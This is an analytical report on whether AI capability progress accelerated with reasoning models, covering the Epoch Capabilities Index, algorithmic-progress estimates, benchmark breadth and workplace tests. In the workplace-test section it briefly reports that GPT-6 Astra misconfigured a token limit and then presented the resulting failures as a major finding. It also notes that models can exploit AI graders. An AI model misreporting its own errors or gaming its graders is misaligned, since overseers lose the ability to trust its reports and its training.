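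The usual reply is that reasoning models do better even with thinking turned off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one example, and DeepSeek-V3 may be another. The version of V3 released two months after R1 is not a reasoning model, but it scored 4 points above the original V3, or 60% of the gap between the original and R1.

This reply still holds after Ord's correction, but it is weaker. On MATH, his line rises by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so writing two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points from training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking should gain 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. Epoch AI's even split and Ord's 82% are therefore compatible and describe much the same data. They differ mainly in how they treat the extra tokens the model writes with thinking off, and in whether they measure the gain in compute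 or in percentage points.

No split of the gains between reasoning training and longer answers can be final. A full comparison would need four results, from a model with and without reasoning training, each giving short and long answers. The missing result is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much as usual. Earlier models gained little from being told to think for longer. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing, then the 28 points on MATH required both the training and the extra tokens. It would then be equally true to attribute all 34 points to training or 28 of them to longer answers. Ord says that the training teaches the model to use long chains of thought.

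His point about cost holds under either description. A correct answer counts the same in the ECI whether the model used a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. An index that measured capability at a fixed cost per question would show a smaller jump in 2024.

Ord's evidence has limits. It covers one pair of models, and a score that cannot exceed 100% cannot keep rising in a straight line, which probably exaggerates the share for Mock AIME. It also provides little information about later generations, for which developers may have used more reinforcement learning to get better answers at the same length, to make even longer answers useful, or both. Separating these effects would require several versions of one model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning, which only the developers have.

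### Effects on estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers often estimate it by combining an index such as the ECI with data on training compute. Reasoning models make these estimates harder to interpret because their higher scores come partly from compute used after training, which the estimates don't count.

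Using the formula above, Ho and colleagues found that b, the part of capability that training compute doesn't explain, rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

The estimate passes one rough check. The frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.25 for growth in compute. With k at 0.168, that would take about 4.5 times as much compute each year, and Epoch AI puts the actual growth at about 4 times. But the annual factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k.

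MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) summarises an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that gave a much higher estimate. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the levels was about 60-fold. The author's overall expectation for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

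Part of the difference between 6 and 60 arises because the two studies measure different things. The higher figure describes how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. They can do this with few resources by training on the outputs of stronger models. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were trained this way.

Reasoning accounts for another part. The higher estimate scores each reasoning model at its highest effort but counts almost none of the compute used after pre-training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 41 without thinking and 50 with it, at the same training compute. Turning thinking on therefore looks like a large gain in training efficiency, although the higher score comes from generating more tokens when the model is used.

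This distortion is larger over shorter periods. If reasoning brought a one-off tenfold gain, as in Epoch AI's central estimate, it would multiply the annual rate by 10 over one year and by about 3.2 over two. Removing the two-year effect would lower the 16-fold estimate to 5-fold and the 60-fold estimate to 19-fold. An annual rate that includes such a gain is a poor guide to the future unless, every year or two, developers find another technique that brings a gain of the same size.

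Gains from reasoning training reasonably belong in the total, like those from any other algorithmic improvement. The case for including gains from longer thinking is weaker, because training compute no longer accounts for all the compute used to reach a score.

Studies of pre-training alone avoid the problem and find slower progress. The MIRI summary cites a rate of about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

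That figure may be too low for frontier models, since the largest training runs in the study used only 10^19 operations. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A test on small models would miss most of their value.

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. Epoch AI had already estimated in May 2025 that the largest training runs were above that level. Much of the ECI's rise in 2026 therefore can't have come from ever larger training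 runs, at least at Anthropic.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. If the errors are larger for recent models, studies that rely on such estimates have understated algorithmic progress. Longer thinking biases these studies in the opposite direction, and there is no public data for comparing the sizes of the two biases. Kaplan's statement also doesn't establish how much reasoning contributed, because "algorithmic progress" covers pre-training, data and reinforcement learning together. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

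### The forecast of a slowdown

If more reinforcement learning drove the fast progress of 2025, that progress might have ended when developers ran out of room to increase it. Epoch AI made this argument in May 2025. Its forecast rested on three observations:

- Reasoning training was still small. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 operations for R1's reinforcement learning, around 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26.
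- It was growing very fast, by a factor of 10 in the four months between o1 and o3.
- Total training compute was growing by only about 4 times a year.

From R1's level, reasoning training would need to grow about 170-fold to reach 10^26 operations. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, that would take seven to eleven months. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total compute, and Epoch AI expected that progress in reasoning models might slow too. It noted, however, that better data or algorithms, rather than more compute, could have produced most of the progress, in which case fast gains could continue.

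The ECI shows no such slowdown. By this report's calculation, the frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (September 2024 to August 2025) and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (August 2025 to June 2026). In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 2 points below the trend, but within its 90% prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November scored above the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reported rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research.

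The reasoning behind the forecast may still have been partly right. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so growth in that compute could have slowed on schedule while something else kept the ECI slope steady. The acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training could have contributed, although it began only in February 2026, a few months before the forecast's one-year horizon ended. Longer thinking could also have helped, since developers added higher effort settings during the same period.

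## Checking whether the gain extends beyond maths and code

The ECI's rise of about 14 points a year reflects only the kinds of task in the index. If reasoning models improved faster on tasks with checkable answers than on others, the index overstates how much overall AI progress has sped up.

### Why checkable answers matter

Reasoning training rewards attempts that a program has found correct, but an essay or a business plan has no single correct answer for a program to check against. Developers have to either pay people to grade the attempts, which is slow, or use an AI judge, which models can learn to exploit.

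Even random grading errors weaken the training signal. If 4 of 16 attempts are good and the grader misjudges 30% of all attempts, more than half of the rewarded attempts are bad. The average value of a good attempt falls from +1.7 to roughly +0.6, and that of a bad attempt rises from −0.6 to roughly −0.2.

If progress differs between checkable tasks and other tasks, the trend in a composite index would depend on its mix of tests. Suppose ability grows by 16 points a year on checkable tasks and by 6 on everything else. An index with 80% of its weight on checkable tasks would then rise by about 14 points a year, and one with 20% would rise by about 8.

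Developers' priorities could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have explicitly targeted maths and programming, the fields that dominate the three measures on which it found acceleration. If the limit is how easily answers can be checked, progress on writing will lag until developers find a better way to grade it. If priorities matter more, models should also lag on checkable tasks that developers haven't trained them for.

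### Results by benchmark in 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in its collection that had results for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | Benefit from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
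| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | Large |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | Clear on average |
| AidanBench | Open-ended creative answers | Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 |
| Lech Mazur's Writing | Creative fiction | Barely visible |
| GeoBench | Locating where a photo was taken | Barely visible |

Checkability explains only part of this. Competition mathematics and fiction fit the theory, but GeoBench does not, because a program can easily measure how far a guess is from the true location. Epoch AI suggests that weak image understanding held models back there and that developers probably put less effort into this task than into mathematics. AidanBench doesn't fit either, because reasoning models did well on it even though its questions are open-ended.

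The 10% figure is also a rough guide to how widely reasoning helped. Some of those benchmarks may have been far too easy or far too hard to show a gain. The selection of benchmarks creates the opposite bias, because test designers prefer questions with clear answers and so include few of the tasks that reasoning is least likely to help with.

These results are dated because they cover o1, o3 and other early reasoning models. Repeating the comparison would be difficult because nearly every frontier model is now a reasoning model.

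Newer tests outside maths and code give mixed results. SpireClimb tests whether models can play the strategy game Slay the Spire by operating the computer themselves. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Epoch AI also found that models struggle to learn from experience on EBR-bench, another recent game-based test. However, a computer can check who won a game, so neither result shows whether the gain extends to tasks without checkable answers.

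### The WeirdML exception

Progress sped up on every measure in Epoch AI's April 2026 report except WeirdML V2. In that benchmark, a model has to write a program that learns to classify unusual data. It gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools.

Epoch AI built an index from each submission's accuracy, correcting for guessing and score ceilings much as it does for the ECI. A single straight line predicted later releases best.

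One explanation is that progress on this kind of task really didn't accelerate. Epoch AI points out that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such a restricted setting. WeirdML is itself a programming test with automatic scoring, so this explanation would mean that a checkable answer isn't enough to produce an acceleration, and that developers also have to train models on similar tasks.

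The other explanation is that about one year of results from before reasoning models is too little to detect a change. If that year contained five evenly spaced record-setting models, with random errors of 3 points around the trend, the 90% interval for the early slope would extend about 9 points a year on either side of the estimate. That is more than the 8-point difference between the ECI's two rates of 6 and 14 points a year.

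The cross-validation also put the fit with separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines at a disadvantage. The first training window ended in January 2025, when few reasoning models existed, so the reasoning line was fitted to very little data. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration. It is even weaker evidence about law, management or writing, because all its tasks are programming.

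### Whether one number is enough

A single index is a good summary if the same models do well on everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the benchmarks that mattered most, so it looks like general capability.

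A much smaller component separated models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work and computer use, and its largest negative weights were on video understanding, VPCT and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and judged it only borderline significant compared with random data.

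The method probably exaggerates the general component. Many models had no score on many benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models. Those filled-in scores may make models look more consistent across tests than they are.

Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two tests. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by 10 points a year, and models released on the same day vary by about 3 points on each skill. The correlation between the skills is 0.89 across three years of releases, but only 0.05 across three months. Benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly over several years even when current models have very different strengths.

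Epoch AI describes two possible causes of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so training that improves it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but faster progress in mathematics would spread to other fields only in the deep one. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

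Research on larger sets of models supports a mixture of general and specific abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six ability structures by how well each predicted held-out answers. The structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted best, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general ability alone. The advantage is small, but the study also found that gains from scale on one benchmark can coincide with losses on another. Many of the models were variants of a few base models, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

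How many abilities researchers find also depends on which tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four axes, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

Ho and colleagues found patterns in the ECI's prediction errors, which are another sign of specialisation. A model trained heavily on code, for example, would beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while one with weak image understanding would fall short on GeoBench. If capability were a single number, the errors would be random.

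*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. If so, ECI scores rising twice as fast need not mean that useful ability grew twice as fast.

### Indices for separate fields

Separate indices show some of the differences that are lost in a single number. Lee found a 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 3, that gap is the difference between scoring 50% and 68%.

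In October 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.4 (released in March) at 157 on its cybersecurity index, GPT-5.5 (released in April) at 162, and both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 171. It warned that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity all have many checkable tasks, so these indices can't show what happened in fields with few such tasks.

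Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* covers more of the economy, with indices for finance, business operations, law, healthcare, engineering and economics. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by how often each kind of task occurs in the profession. But the indices share most of their tests. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, together make up between 45% and 70% of each index. Similar trends in law and finance would therefore be weaker evidence of general progress than if the two indices were independent.

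### The move towards professional tasks

The two main indices have become broader. The data behind the ECI now include tests of office work and computer use. The Artificial Analysis index gives a quarter of its weight to knowledge work, though coding and science still make up half.

This weakens the maths-and-code objection for the newest models, but much less for the claim about 2024. The position of 2024 models depends mainly on older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. An office-work test added in 2026 can't show whether office skills accelerated in 2024 unless someone also runs it on the older models.

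Professional tests also differ from ordinary professional work. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents from scratch. The designers then used AI models to help make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of the jobs. About 90% of the tasks require a text response, and graders score the output against a written list of criteria. Developers can use similar lists as training rewards, so the lists that make professional tasks easier to grade may also make them easier to train on.

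The measured gain also depends on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase gives models thousands of messages, transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. An index that gives partial credit can rise for a long time before a model completes many whole projects.

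### Tuning and contamination

Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability if test questions leak into the training data (contamination) or if developers tune a model to the test. Developers can do this tuning without seeing the test questions, for example by training the model on new tasks that closely resemble them.

Neither problem creates an acceleration if it inflates scores by the same amount every year. But reasoning training made tuning more effective, because developers could now reward models for solving thousands of problems similar to those in a benchmark. By a rough calculation, tuning would have had to raise scores from 50% to about 64% across the collection to produce the whole 4.7-point jump of September 2024 on benchmarks with a slope of 3. That is a lot for tuning alone, but it could plausibly have contributed part of the jump.

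Test designers can partly address this by keeping questions private, which prevents direct leaks, and by replacing them regularly, which limits the damage if some do leak. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* bases its official ranking on private tasks. About every six months, it makes some of them public and retires older public ones. Developers can still train on imitations of the private tasks, because the public ones show what they are like.

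Independent runs, such as those by Artificial Analysis, prevent selective reporting but not tuning, because a tuned model will still do well in an independent run.

Epoch AI also tested models on the sequel to Slay the Spire, released in 2026, because the original is almost ten years old and models know a lot about it from training. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest level, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show greater skill, but the result suggests that the model wasn't relying only on memorised advice.

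### Comparing index scores with real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In its earlier *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher chose three of the organisation's tasks, and the AI agents failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task.

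The graders used Epoch AI's standards for its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that the organisation could hand the task over to the model. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

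Hong tested newer models in November. The table compares the leaders' results with their ECI scores from the same month.

| Model | Month | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Nearly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

In October, models 3 points apart on the index had equal results on workplace tasks. In November, two models that nearly tied on the index differed by 17 percentage points on workplace tasks. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

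The 17-point gap is large but imprecise. If the November test also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 90% interval for the average gap would run from about 3 to 31 points. Epoch AI's work also involves an unusual amount of research and data analysis, so another employer could find a different gap.

Another November test of performance on work tasks did give a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they judged it poor at software engineering. Neither test shows that the ECI has the wrong order, but together they show that a near-tie on the index is little help in choosing a model for a particular job.

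One reason is that strengths can make up for weaknesses in an average, but not in many jobs. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe statistical models in which a test-taker succeeds at a task only if it has every skill the task requires. If a project needs five skills and an AI model manages one of them only half the time, it can't complete more than half of such projects, however good it is at the other four. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found similar unevenness when using Fable 5.2. He considers it close to expert level on most intellectual computer tasks, but still well behind people in important parts of many of them.

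Performance on paid work is nevertheless rising. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. Human evaluators judge every result. The best rate rose from 2.5% at the test's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5, which scored 3.8 points lower than Fable 5 on the ECI, reached 6.3%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the models account for only part of the increase.

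This is good evidence of progress outside maths and code, but not of an acceleration, because scores on a hard test rise faster and faster at first even if capability grows steadily. Checking for an acceleration requires comparable results from before reasoning models, but models from 2023 would probably score close to zero on these projects. Researchers could instead give old and new models easier professional tasks that GPT-4 could sometimes complete, and have people judge the results.
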